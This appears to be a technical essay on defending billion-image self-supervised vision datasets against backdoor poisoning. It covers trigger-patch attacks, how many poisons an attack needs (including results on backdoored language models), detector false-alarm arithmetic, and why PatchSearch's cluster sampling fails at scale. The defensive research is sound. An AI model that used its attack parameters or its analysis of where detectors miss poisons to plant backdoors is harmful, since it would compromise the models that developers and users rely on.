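# Detecting Poisoned Images in Billion-Image Self-Supervised Datasets: What the Defenses Cost and Whether They Scale

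## What does it mean to search a billion unlabeled images for poisons?

Self-supervised learning methods train neural networks on unlabeled data. In computer vision, they produce an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other programs use the embedding to classify the image, estimate depth in it or find similar pictures. Because the training needs no labels, developers can use any images they collect, and the largest collections now hold billions of pictures from the web and social media. Nobody checks these pictures one by one. An attacker can therefore plant a hidden fault in an encoder by publishing altered images and waiting for a crawler to pick some of them up, without needing access to the developer's computers.

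A poison is a training image that an attacker has altered or planted. In the attacks that matter here, the poisons share a pattern, called the trigger, and training on them gives the encoder a backdoor. The encoder still works normally on ordinary images, but a classifier built on it misclassifies images that contain the trigger. Searching a collection for poisons means deciding whether to keep each training image, without knowing what the trigger looks like, which kind of image carries it, or whether there has been an attack. The best-known detectors do this well on about 130,000 images, and a billion is nearly eight thousand times as many.

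### Training an encoder without labels

The training task has to come from the images themselves. One approach makes two altered copies of an image, called views, by cropping it at random and shifting its colors. It then trains the network to give both views nearly the same embedding. A crop of a dog's head and a crop of its hind legs share few pixels, so the network has to learn which things tend to appear together. The network could also match the views without learning anything, by giving every image the same embedding. Contrastive methods such as MoCo prevent this by pushing the embeddings of different images apart.

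Many recent encoders use a teacher and a student instead, a scheme that Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, set out compactly. The two networks have the same architecture. Training changes the student's weights $\theta$ directly, while the teacher's weights $\bar\theta$ follow as a slow average:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \lambda\bar\theta + (1-\lambda)\theta, \quad \lambda \text{ close to } 1.$$

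Each network converts a view into probabilities over a large set of prototypes, which are roughly unnamed categories. Training the student minimizes $-p^t(x_1)^\top \log p^s(x_2)$, where $p^t(x_1)$ is the teacher's output for one view and $p^s(x_2)$ is the student's output for another. To keep the two networks from producing the same output for every image, the method subtracts a running average from the teacher's output and makes its distribution more peaked.

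The other main approach hides part of the image and trains the network to restore it. A masked autoencoder cuts the image into small square patches and drops typically 75% of them. The encoder processes the rest, and a smaller network, the decoder, fills in the missing pixels. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, trained an encoder called Pixio this way on 2 billion web images. They hid larger blocks than usual because a network can restore a single missing patch by copying from its neighbors. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta encoder of the same name that combines both approaches by matching views and predicting the teacher's output for hidden patches.

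To use the finished encoder, a developer usually freezes it and trains a linear classifier on top. This is a single layer with one list of weights per class. It multiplies each list with the embedding to get a score and picks the class with the highest one. Training it takes few labeled images. The experiments below often used only 1% of the labels, or about 13 images per class. A classifier this simple can't correct the encoder's mistakes, so if the encoder places a panda among the Rottweilers, the classifier will label it a Rottweiler.

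### The patch attack

Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, exploited this. Their attacker picks a target category, say Rottweilers, and a trigger, a square of blurry colored blocks made by enlarging a random 4×4-pixel image. The attacker pastes the trigger at random positions on pictures of Rottweilers, where it covers about 5% of the image, and releases them, but controls no labels or training settings. A developer trains an encoder on a collection that includes these pictures, and someone trains a linear classifier on the encoder with clean labeled images. The classifier passes its ordinary tests, but it often labels a picture of something else "Rottweiler" when the trigger is pasted on it.

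The usual test bed is ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 categories and about 127,000 training images. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on half the images of one category, which gives about 650 poisons, or a poison rate of 0.5%. They repeated this for ten pairs of category and trigger. With an encoder trained by a method called BYOL, the classifier assigned on average 1,442 of the 4,950 triggered test images from other categories to the target category, an attack success rate of about 29%. The count ranged from 289 images when the target was vacuum cleaners to 3,682 when it was gas masks. With a clean encoder, the average was 15. The attack did not reduce accuracy on clean images. In *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues measured a success rate of 34.5% with a larger encoder at the same poison rate,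 and 51.2% at twice that rate.

Saha and colleagues hypothesize that the encoder associates the trigger with a category because the trigger is rigid. It looks nearly the same in both views of an image, so detecting it is an easy way to match them, and since it occurs only on Rottweilers, the encoder comes to treat it as a feature of Rottweilers. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, give much the same account for networks that sort images into groups. Saha and colleagues also tested whether the association arises when random crops include the trigger in only one view and training pulls the two views together. When they let the trigger appear in only one view, the average number of misassigned images with MoCo v2 fell from 461 to 52, so that explanation fails, at least for this attack.

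Yet Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, made a stronger attack using a mechanism close to the one that the control experiment seemed to rule out. Each of their poisons places a picture of an unrelated object, with the trigger added, beside a picture from the target category, so that one random crop is likely to contain the first and another crop the second. On ImageNet-100, this raised the attack success rate over earlier attacks by 1.2% to 45.9%. Trigger and category can probably become linked in more than one way, so a detector built around one of them may miss poisons that rely on another.

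Masked autoencoders seem less vulnerable. In tests by Saha and colleagues, the number of misassigned images rose only from 13 to 82. But for these models they adjusted the whole encoder on labeled data, not just a linear layer, and Tejankar and colleagues later found that this alone cuts the number for a different encoder from 1,709 to 686. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from this adjustment. The result also gives little reason to think DINOv3 and its relatives are safe, because they match views and masked autoencoders do not.

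The number of poisons matters too. Saha and colleagues could hardly tell a backdoored MoCo v2 encoder from a clean one when they poisoned 0.05% of the images, or about 60. On the full ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, the attack worked at a rate of 0.1%. That is a smaller share than the standard 0.5% in the smaller experiments, but it amounts to about 1,300 poisons instead of 650. If the count matters more than the share, poisons in a billion images could be far rarer than in any laboratory test, and a search would need a much lower false-alarm rate to be useful.

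### How large the real collections are

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) compares three well-known pipelines for assembling training images: LAION-5B, DataComp and the one behind DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. The table adds newer collections, including the one Mishra, Lin and colleagues (2026) drew from Facebook and Instagram for *Xray-Visual Models*. They give two sizes for their final image set, 10 billion and 15 billion pairs.

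| Collection | Content | Before selection | After selection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-5B | images with text | 12–15 billion downloaded | 5.85 billion | Gupta and Passerone |
| DataComp | images with text | 12.8 billion | up to 1 billion | Gupta and Passerone |
| DINOv2 | images | 1.2 billion | 142 million | Gupta and Passerone |
| DINOv3 (2025) | images | about 17 billion | 1.69 billion | Siméoni and colleagues |
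| Pixio (2025) | images | 2 billion | 2 billion, sampled by difficulty | Yang and colleagues |
| LingBot-Vision (2026) | images | about 2 billion | 161 million | Fu and colleagues |
| Xray-Visual (2026) | images and videos with text | over 100 billion | 10–15 billion image–text pairs | Mishra and colleagues |

Research on the attacks has not moved to billion-image datasets. Chen and colleagues ran their main comparison on ImageNet-100. In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues used ImageNet-10, ImageNet-Dogs and STL-10, which are about as small or smaller.

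The two size columns differ because of curation, the collecting, filtering and selecting of images before training. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started from Instagram images that had already passed the platform's content moderation. They computed a DINOv2 embedding for each image and grouped the embeddings into clusters on five levels, from 200 million small clusters up to 25,000 large ones. Then they sampled evenly across the clusters so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. They also added images that resemble those in chosen seed datasets, and included some public datasets unchanged.

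They do this because it improves the encoder. In a shorter training run, an encoder trained on the curated mixture scored 87.0% on a benchmark of plant and animal species, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the raw pool. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), an overview of this line of encoders, also ranks the quality of DINOv2's training set above its size.

None of these steps is designed to detect poisons, and selecting images that resemble the seed datasets could even raise the proportion of poisoned images. The seed datasets include ImageNet, so an attacker who pastes triggers on pictures of an ImageNet category is poisoning the kind of image the pipeline is meant to keep. DINOv2's curation kept about one candidate in eight. In the worst case, where every poisoned image survived such a cut, the poison rate would rise roughly eightfold, though no one has measured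 this.

### Where a check can run

At download, the defender has the image file, its web address, the time of the crawl and sometimes a caption. The defender can check where the image came from, although an attacker who has bought an expired domain can serve new images from an old address. The defender can also examine the pixels of each image individually, but without embeddings can't yet compare it with the rest of the collection.

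During curation, image embeddings become available, making it possible to find neighbors, clusters and near-duplicates across the whole collection. The embeddings come from an encoder trained earlier on other data. This encoder presumably lacks the backdoor, which makes it safer to use but possibly less sensitive to the poison. It has never associated the trigger with anything, so it may well place a Rottweiler with a colored square among all the other Rottweilers. This approach also depends on trusting very few models. Siméoni and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both curated with DINOv2 encoders, and the system in *Learning from Next-Frame Prediction* (2026) uses DINOv2 embeddings as its training targets.

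A defender can search more accurately by first training a search model, an encoder trained on the suspect images only to help find the poisons. If the attack works, the search model learns the backdoor. Poisons then lie close together in its embedding space, and pasting a trigger on other images noticeably moves their embeddings. Tejankar and colleagues built their detector, PatchSearch, on this behavior. It trains an encoder on all the images, uses it to find and remove the poisons, then trains the final encoder on the rest. This method requires a training run before the search can begin.

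Curation can overlap with the use of a search model, since both can involve training a model on unvetted data and using it to score every image. Yang and colleagues did this to get visual variety, not to find poisons. They trained a preliminary Pixio model on their raw data, recorded how badly it restored each of the 2 billion images, and favored the difficult ones when they sampled images for the final training.

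The last chance to detect poisoning comes after the encoder is trained. The defender then has the weights and can run any test image through them, and someone who only downloads the encoder has nothing else to work with. A check may try to reconstruct the trigger by optimization, but this only indicates whether the encoder is backdoored. To find the poisoned images, the defender still has to search the dataset.

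### What one look at every image costs

Comparing such different methods takes a common unit. The reference case is a collection of 1 billion images at 224×224 pixels, with an encoder of the size known as ViT-B, which needs about 35 billion floating-point operations per image. An Nvidia A100 GPU is assumed to sustain $1.5\times10^{14}$ operations per second, roughly half its advertised peak for 16-bit arithmetic. One pass over the collection then takes

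$$\frac{10^{9}\times 3.5\times10^{10}}{1.5\times10^{14}} \approx 2.3\times10^{5}\ \text{seconds} \approx 65\ \text{GPU-hours}.$$

At $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $130. The hourly rate is a round assumption for 2026, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of a hundred to change the conclusion.

The speed is the more doubtful assumption. It works out to about 4,300 images per second, but Mishra and colleagues report 227 images per second for a ViT-B encoder on a single V100, an older GPU. At that rate, a billion images would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, which would still cost only about $2,400 at the same hourly price. The older chip explains part of the difference in speed. If they timed training steps, that explains more of it, because a training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as computing an embedding.

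The estimate leaves out downloading, storing and decoding the images, which take up about 150 terabytes uncompressed at this resolution. The embeddings take up about 1.5 terabytes, at 768 two-byte numbers per image, so later steps that use only embeddings handle about a hundredth as much data.

Embedding passes of this kind are routine. Fu and colleagues used a ViT-B encoder to embed their pool of 2 billion images, about twice the reference case. A check that needs one embedding per image could share that pass and add almost no compute.

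### Three ways of failing to scale

People who say a defense "does not scale" may mean that it needs too much computation, which depends on how often the method runs the encoder. Ten runs per image take 650 GPU-hours in the reference case. A thousand take 65,000 GPU-hours, or $130,000 at the assumed price, which a large laboratory could pay if it had good reason to. Methods that train the full encoder an extra time need much more computation still. Money, sampling or a smaller encoder can at least reduce this obstacle.

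A faster computer doesn't help a method that has too little detection power. Such a method may finish on time but miss the poisons because they form too small a group to stand out, or it may flag so many clean images that the poisons are hard to pick out. If the method searches with a trained model, it can find only poisons that have affected that model. An attack can apparently do harm and still affect the model too weakly to be detected with it. Tejankar and colleagues saw this on ImageNet-100 with a small encoder trained by MoCo v2. The attack succeeded on 14.2% of triggered images, but the backdoor was too weak for PatchSearch to find the poisons, so they had to search with a larger encoder.

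A method may also rely on something a defender at this scale doesn't have. Gupta and Passerone's detectors are ordinary classifiers that need little compute and work on embeddings from an existing encoder. They did well on 176,200 images, but they learn from examples of poisoned images, so someone must know the attack, or one like it, beforehand.

Other defenses need images that are known to be clean. To remove the backdoor, Saha and colleagues trained a new encoder to imitate the faulty one, using only clean images. With clean images equal to 25% of ImageNet-100, misassigned images fell from 1,683 to 38, while accuracy on clean images dropped from 50.1% to 44.6%. With 5%, accuracy dropped to 32.1%. A few people could inspect a quarter of ImageNet-100 by hand, since that is about 32,000 images, but a quarter of a billion-image collection is 250 million. Perhaps 32,000 well-chosen images would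 be enough for the larger collection too, but the experiment doesn't show whether the defense depends on the share of clean images or their number.

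## How few poisons must be found, and how many false alarms are affordable?

A detector's true positive rate $t$ is the share of poisons that it flags. Its false positive rate $f$ is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. A defender also wants to know the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged images that are poisons. Precision depends on both rates and on how rare poisons are in the dataset.

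If a share $\pi$ of $N$ images are poisons, the detector flags $\pi t N$ poisons and $(1-\pi) f N$ clean images. The precision is therefore

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose that 1 billion images include 1,000 poisons, and that a detector flags 95% of the poisons and 0.1% of the clean images. It flags 950 poisons and about 1 million clean images, so its precision is about 0.1%, and 50 poisons stay in the training set. On ImageNet-100 with the usual 650 poisons, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 620 poisons and 126 clean images, for a precision of 83%. Precision is lower on the billion images because poisons are about 5,000 times rarer there.

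Catching all 1,000 poisons would barely change the precision. For half of the flagged images to be poisons, the defender needs $f = \pi t/(1-\pi) \approx 9.5\times10^{-7}$, or about one false alarm per million clean images, which is about a thousandth of the rate in the example.

The usual test bed, a poisoned ImageNet-100, is too small to show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough for a billion-image dataset. Even if the detector flags none of the roughly 126,000 clean images, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false positive rate is about 3/126,000, or one in 42,000. At that rate, a billion images would produce about 24,000 false alarms. To demonstrate a rate below one in a million, a detector would have to process about 3 million clean images without flagging any.

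Published precision figures don't apply to a billion-image dataset either. Chen and colleagues tested a detector called Beatrix on CIFAR-10, a dataset of very small images, and flagged every image scoring above the 95th percentile. Beatrix caught 96% of the images poisoned by their own attack, with 95% precision. Those figures are consistent with a test that had about as many poisoned images as clean ones and a false positive rate near 5%. In the billion-image example, a 5% false positive rate would produce 50 million false alarms and lower precision to about 0.002%.

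### Deleting flagged images or looking at them

How much the low precision matters depends on what the defender does with flagged images. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) explain that the defender can either set a score threshold or remove a fixed percentage of the data. Removal mainly requires that poisons rank near the top.

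In the example, deleting every flagged image removes a million clean ones, or 0.1% of the collection. DINOv3's curation already dropped about 90% of its pool for other reasons, so the loss is probably negligible on average. This is a guess from the proportions, since no one appears to have measured how much accuracy an encoder loses from such a deletion at this scale.

Having people review the flagged images is much harder. At five seconds each, a million images take about 1,390 hours, or roughly eight months of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $20 an hour, that costs $28,000, more than 200 times the $130 estimated for embedding the whole collection. The reviewer would see one poison about every 90 minutes and would probably overlook some of them. Reviewers also can't spot poisons with invisible triggers, such as those used by CTRL and BLTO, two earlier attacks that Chen and colleagues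 tested. CTRL almost completely failed on ImageNet-100, but BLTO succeeded on 45% of triggered images with MoCo v2.

Reviewing every image without a detector is infeasible because it would take 1.4 million hours at the same speed. Saha and colleagues say that inspecting a dataset by hand costs about as much as labeling it.

The defender can also combine deletion and inspection by deleting all the flagged images and having someone look at a random 10,000 of them. The inspection takes about 14 hours and should turn up nine or ten poisons. If the trigger is visible, finding the same colored square in several pictures would be strong evidence of an attack, and the defender could then search for that square among the images the detector had passed. Deletion alone doesn't reveal that there was an attack. The number of flags doesn't help, because the number of false alarms would vary by about 1,000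 either way by chance, and the attack adds only 950 flags.

### When false alarms fall on rare subjects

An average loss of 0.1% could still remove some subjects entirely, because false alarms aren't necessarily spread evenly. Many detectors flag traits that rare subjects share with poisons, such as forming small, tight groups or being unlike neighboring images. A million deleted images could be every picture of 100 subjects that have 10,000 pictures each, rather than one in a thousand pictures of every subject. The encoder would then train without any images of those subjects, though its overall accuracy might hardly change.

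There is little evidence on whether poison detectors wrongly flag images of some subjects more than others. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) repeats a warning that filters applied without attention to context are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences". The warning is about data filtering in general, and the paper doesn't measure this effect for poison detectors. Still, it makes sense to count the flagged images by subject before deleting any.

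Such a count might even help with detection. If a defender sorted the billion images into 25,000 clusters, the number at the coarsest level of DINOv3's curation, an average cluster would hold 40,000 images and receive 40 false alarms. In an attack on Rottweilers, most of the 950 flagged poisons could land in one cluster and raise its count to nearly 1,000. That cluster would stand out if false alarms were spread evenly, but in practice other clusters would stand out too, perhaps because a museum photographs all its beetles on the same card. A person can tell the difference by looking at a few dozen images, which takes far less time than reviewing every flagged image.

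### Does an attacker need a fixed share or a fixed number?

The example assumed 1,000 poisons, which is far too few if attacks need to poison a fixed share of the data. The standard poisoning rate for ImageNet-100, 0.5%, would mean 5 million poisons in a billion images, and those would be much easier to find. If attacks instead need a fixed number of poisons, 1,000 may be more than enough.

The first good evidence came from models trained on captioned images. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) pasted a small checkerboard on images and paired them with captions naming the target category. With 300 poisons among 3 million images (0.01%), the attack succeeded about half the time when the model classified images by comparing them with text descriptions. A linear classifier on the same embeddings was sometimes unaffected.

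They then kept the number of poisons fixed and changed the amount of clean data. To save computation, they measured how much more alike the embeddings of two images become when both carry the trigger. With 300 poisons, the effect was nearly the same for every dataset size from 50,000 to 3 million images, although the poisoned share of the dataset fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisons, it stayed steady up to a million images and weakened at 2 and 3 million. Above some number of poisons, extra clean data therefore seems to do little to weaken the effect, but that number may rise as the dataset grows. Their largest dataset was also less than 1/300 the size of a billion-image one.

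*ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes a later attack that works through the captions and reports tests that kept the share of poisons fixed while the dataset grew. The success rate rose quickly once there were enough poisons and then leveled off. It should have stayed flat if only the share mattered, so this result also suggests that the number of poisons matters.

The largest test so far was on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack worked if the finished model produced gibberish after the phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the largest model's training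 text, close to the one in a million in the worked example.

This result may not apply to encoders, because the larger datasets in the main comparison went to larger models, which learn more from each example and so may have offset the dilution. A ViT-B encoder stays the same size however many images it trains on. Souly and colleagues also varied the clean data at a fixed model size, but only from half to double the normal amount. When they fine-tuned the same 8-billion-parameter model on different amounts of clean data, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

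The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs also varies. In 161 fine-tuning runs, *SilentCall* (2026) found no backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data. If an attacker only wants to make a model worse overall, the poisoned share of the data does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a language model's loss of quality on clean text grows roughly as a power of that share.

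*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyzes a simple classifier trained on labeled data, where the attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to a share $\pi$ of one class and changes the labels. If the classifier can't learn new features, the strength needed grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If it can, the strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, because the classifier develops a detector for the trigger. Reducing the poisoned share from 0.5% to one in a million would then require a trigger about 8 times as strong, rather than 71 times. This makes very small shares look less safe, but the result can't show that a fixed number of poisons is enough, because the derivation assumes unlimited data and doesn't include the number of poisons.

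For encoders trained on images alone, no published experiment appears to have separated the effect of the number of poisoned images from the effect of their share of the dataset. Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported attack success rates above 90% with 0.5% of the images poisoned in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning* (2022). Chen and colleagues still exceeded 50% after poisoning 0.2% of ImageNet-100, or about 250 images. But in a dataset of fixed size, changing the number of poisoned images also changes their share.

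The closest evidence is Saha and colleagues' run on the full ImageNet, and it points weakly the other way. Compared with their smaller experiment, which used the same category, trigger and training method, this run had twice as many poisoned images, but they made up only a fifth as large a share of the dataset. The model classified about 2% of the triggered test images as Rottweilers, compared with 9% in the smaller experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the full ImageNet has ten times as many categories, and many of the misclassified images were assigned to other dog breeds.

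Image-only encoders may also differ, because an attacker who writes captions can tie the trigger directly to the word "Rottweiler". Without captions, the encoder has to learn the link from pictures in which the trigger and a Rottweiler appear together. Saha and colleagues put the trigger on half the Rottweilers in ImageNet-100 and on all of them in the full ImageNet. A billion web images may contain hundreds of thousands of Rottweilers, nearly all without the trigger. Perhaps the poisoned share of the target category matters more than the number of poisons or their share of the whole dataset. If so, an attacker would do best to choose a rare category. An experiment could test much of this by keeping the number of poisons at 650 and adding clean images, first from other categories and then from the target category.

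### What a detector must achieve in each case

The table shows how the same hypothetical detector, with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, would perform against four versions of the attack on a billion images. All the figures are calculated from the formula.

| Poisons the attacker plants | Precision | Poisons left | False positive rate for a precision of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
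| 5 million (0.5%) | 83% | 250,000 | 1 in 210 |
| 100,000 (0.01%) | 9% | 5,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| 250 | 0.02% | about 12 | 1 in 4.2 million |

A detector can stop an attack without finding every poison, as long as too few remain for the attack to work. If an attack needs $K$ poisons and the attacker plants $M$, the detector has to catch more than a share $1-K/M$. Suppose first that success depends on the poisoned share of the dataset, and that 0.5% works while 0.05% fails, as with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100. In a billion-image dataset, the detector then has to cut 5 million poisons to 500,000, so catching 90% is enough. At that detection rate, the false positive rate can reach nearly 0.5% before most of the flagged images are clean. Detectors tested on ImageNet-100 would face much the same problem at a billion images, but would need more compute.

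If 300 poisons suffice at any scale, an attacker who plants 1,000 fails once the detector catches more than 70% of them. That detection rate is modest, and a defender who deletes flagged images can tolerate the million false alarms. But the attacker can plant more. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. If all of those were poisoned, the detector would have to catch more than 99.25% to leave fewer than 300. Some attacks need even fewer poisons. Carlini and Terzis changed the label a model gave one chosen picture in 40% of attempts by putting three captioned copies of it among 3 million images.

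A defender who wants people to confirm each poison needs the one-in-a-million false positive rate, and a single detector is unlikely to provide it. Two detectors run in sequence could, if each flags 0.1% of the clean images and their errors are independent. Together they would flag about 1,000 clean images and 900 of the 1,000 poisons, which one person could review in under three hours. Real errors are rarely independent, because both detectors tend to flag the same unusual images. Even so, the first detector greatly reduces the compute the second one needs. A method that runs the encoder a thousand times per image would take about 65 GPU-hours on the million images that the first detector flags, instead of 65,000 on the whole collection.

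## Would PatchSearch's clustering and scoring work on a billion images?

PatchSearch runs the encoder about a thousand times to score a single image. Tejankar and colleagues limited the computation by scoring only about 8,000 of the 127,000 images in ImageNet-100, then training a small classifier on the poisons they found. The classifier takes little compute per image and can be run on a dataset of any size. The search for its training examples is harder to scale, because poisons may be spread so thinly among a billion images that a search of 8,000 finds none.

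### From clusters to a suspicious patch

The defender first trains a search model on the suspect images and uses it to compute an embedding for each one. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into 1,000 clusters. It starts with provisional cluster centers, then repeatedly assigns each embedding to the nearest center and moves each center to the average of the embeddings assigned to it. The poisoned images should end up together because the search model has learned the trigger.

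PatchSearch next looks for the part of an image that put it in its cluster. Explanation methods normally need a classifier, and there is none without labels, so PatchSearch builds one from the clusters. Each cluster center serves as the weights for one class, and an image's score for that class is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the center.

This makes it possible to use Grad-CAM, a method that shows which regions of an image raised a class score. A late layer of the network holds a set of feature maps $A^k$, each a coarse grid that records where in the image some feature occurs. Grad-CAM measures how strongly the score $y$ responds to each map, averages that response over the grid, and adds up the maps with these averages as weights:

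$$H = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \text{average over the grid of } \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k}.$$

The result $H$ is a heatmap. PatchSearch cuts out the 60×60-pixel window with the most heat. In a poisoned Rottweiler image, the window should contain the colored square, and in a clean one it may contain the dog's muzzle.

The heatmap alone can't show that an image is poisoned, because a muzzle can explain a cluster as well as a trigger can. PatchSearch therefore pastes the patch on 1,000 other images, embeds them again, and counts how many move into the cluster that the patch came from. This count is the image's poison score. The test images are the ones closest to their cluster centers. These images are hard to move, and a few poisoned ones among them do no harm. A truck image usually stays in its cluster when a muzzle is pasted on it, but a trigger that the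 encoder has learned can move it to another cluster.

The search proceeds in rounds. Each round scores two random images from every remaining cluster, ranks the clusters by their highest score, and drops the lowest 25%. Suspicious clusters survive longer, so more of their images are scored. When no clusters are left, the method takes the 20 patches with the highest scores and trains the small classifier to recognize them. The positive examples are training images with one of the 20 patches pasted at a random position, and the negative examples are the same images unaltered. Some of the negatives are actually poisoned, so Tejankar and colleagues leave out the highest-scoring images and stop training early. They average five such classifiers, run the result on the whole dataset, and delete every image it flags.

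### What the search found in ImageNet-100

Tejankar and colleagues tested PatchSearch on the same ten pairs of trigger and target category that Saha and colleagues used. With a small encoder trained by BYOL and 0.5% of the images poisoned, it caught 98.0% of the poisons with a precision of 58.8%. It deleted about 1,115 images per test, and about 460 of those were clean, a false positive rate of roughly 0.36%. With a ViT-B encoder trained by MoCo-v3, it caught 98.8% with a precision of 48.3%, which implies a false positive rate of about 0.64%.

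Deleting these images removed almost all of the backdoor's effect. With ViT-B, the number of triggered test images assigned to the target category fell from 1,709 to 40, compared with 27 for an encoder trained without poisoned images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 70.6% to 70.2%. The search took 1.5 hours on four RTX 3090 GPUs, while training the encoder took about 16 hours.

A false positive rate of 0.36% would mean 3.6 million false alarms in a billion images, which a defender could delete but not review.

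The rate also depends on whether the dataset is poisoned. When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on a clean dataset, it deleted about 6,000 images, or nearly 5%, which is about 13 times the BYOL rate. This is probably because the search always returns 20 patches. If none of them contains a trigger, the classifier learns to recognize their ordinary content, which also appears in many clean images. A large number of deletions is therefore, if anything, a sign that the search found no trigger. At the clean dataset's rate, such a search of a billion images would delete 47 million of them and leave any poisoned images in place.

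Qian, Xue and colleagues got much worse results in *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023), where they reran the official PatchSearch code with ViT-B and MoCo-v3 at the same poison rate. PatchSearch caught 84.4% of the poisoned images at a precision of 5.4%, and deleted about 12,800 images per test, including almost 10% of the clean ones. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 69.3% to 66.9%. In the test with Rottweilers, only two of the top 20 patches contained the trigger, whereas Tejankar and colleagues reported an average of more than 19. Qian and colleagues had to train their own encoders because the original ones weren't public, which may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

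In the same Rottweiler test, PatchSearch still cut the attack success rate from 63.9% to 0.4%. Two images with the trigger among the 20 were apparently enough to train the classifier to detect it, though it also raised many false alarms. This matters for larger datasets, where PatchSearch may not find 20 images that all contain the trigger.

Qian and colleagues' method, PoisonCAM, replaces Grad-CAM with a more direct test. It hides a 60×60 window at 256 random positions, embeds the image each time, and records which positions push the embedding out of its cluster or away from the center. The rest closely follows PatchSearch. PoisonCAM caught 98.7% of the poisons at a precision of 49.3%, almost exactly what Tejankar and colleagues reported for PatchSearch. The two groups disagree about how reliably Grad-CAM finds the trigger, but they agree on how well the method works once the trigger is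 found.

### Why 8,000 images are not enough

Suppose the search starts with $l$ clusters, scores $s$ images from each in every round, and drops a share $r$ of the clusters after each round. The number of images it scores is

$$ls\left(1+(1-r)+(1-r)^2+\dots\right)=\frac{ls}{r}=\frac{1000\times 2}{0.25}=8{,}000.$$

The size of the dataset doesn't appear in this formula. With unchanged settings, PatchSearch would score 8,000 images out of a billion, which would take an A100 about half an hour at the speed assumed in the reference case.

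PatchSearch would also almost certainly miss the poisons. In ImageNet-100, a cluster holds 127 images on average, so 650 poisons could fill five clusters, and two random images from each would almost certainly include a poison. With 1,000 clusters, a billion images would average a million per cluster. Even if 1,000 poisons all landed in one cluster, two random images from it would have a 0.2% chance of including one. An average cluster survives four rounds and supplies eight images, which raises the chance to 0.8%, so the search would most likely drop the cluster without testing a poison.

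The poisons are also unlikely to get a cluster of their own. k-means minimizes the total squared distance between embeddings and their centers, and a small group adds little to that total wherever its center is. Vo, Khalidov and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with points on a line: 5,000 between 0.9 and 1.1, two at 2 and two at 3. A person would put three centers at 1, 2 and 3, but k-means splits the large group in half and merges the two small ones because that gives a lower total. When they divided 743 million web images into 10,000 clusters, pictures of websites were spread across about 300 of them.

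They also cite a theoretical result that, when there are many clusters, the density of centers follows $p^{d/(d+2)}$, where $p$ is the density of the data and $d$ is the number of dimensions. For a ViT-B embedding with 768 dimensions, the exponent is 0.997, so a group of images gets a share of the centers close to its share of the images. By that rule, 1,000 poisons in a billion images would probably get their first cluster when there are about a million clusters in total. This is only a rule of thumb, since real embeddings don't use all their dimensions evenly.

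Tejankar and colleagues measured something similar on a small scale by varying the search settings. The table gives some of their results for ViT-B, with ambulances as the target category and 0.5% of the images poisoned.

| Clusters | Images scored per cluster and round | Clusters dropped per round | Share of dataset scored | Poisons among the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 25% | 0.7% | 0% |
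| 100 | 8 | 25% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 100 | 10 | 25% | 3.3% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 25% | 6.4% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 25% | 12.7% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 8 | 90% | 7.0% | 100% |

With 100 clusters, an average cluster holds about 1,270 images, and the poisons could make up half of one. Scoring two images per round should hit a poison fairly often, yet the top 20 contained none, so missing the poisons can't fully explain the result. A cluster this coarse probably formed around ambulances rather than the trigger, in which case Grad-CAM highlights the ambulance and the method pastes the wrong patch. The jump from 0% to 100% between eight images and ten also suggests that luck played a large part, since each entry seems to come from a single run.

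Coarse clusters therefore make the search less likely to sample a poisoned image and less likely to detect one that it samples.

### What finer clusters would cost

The straightforward remedy is to keep the clusters as small as in ImageNet-100. At 127 images each, a billion images need 7.9 million clusters.

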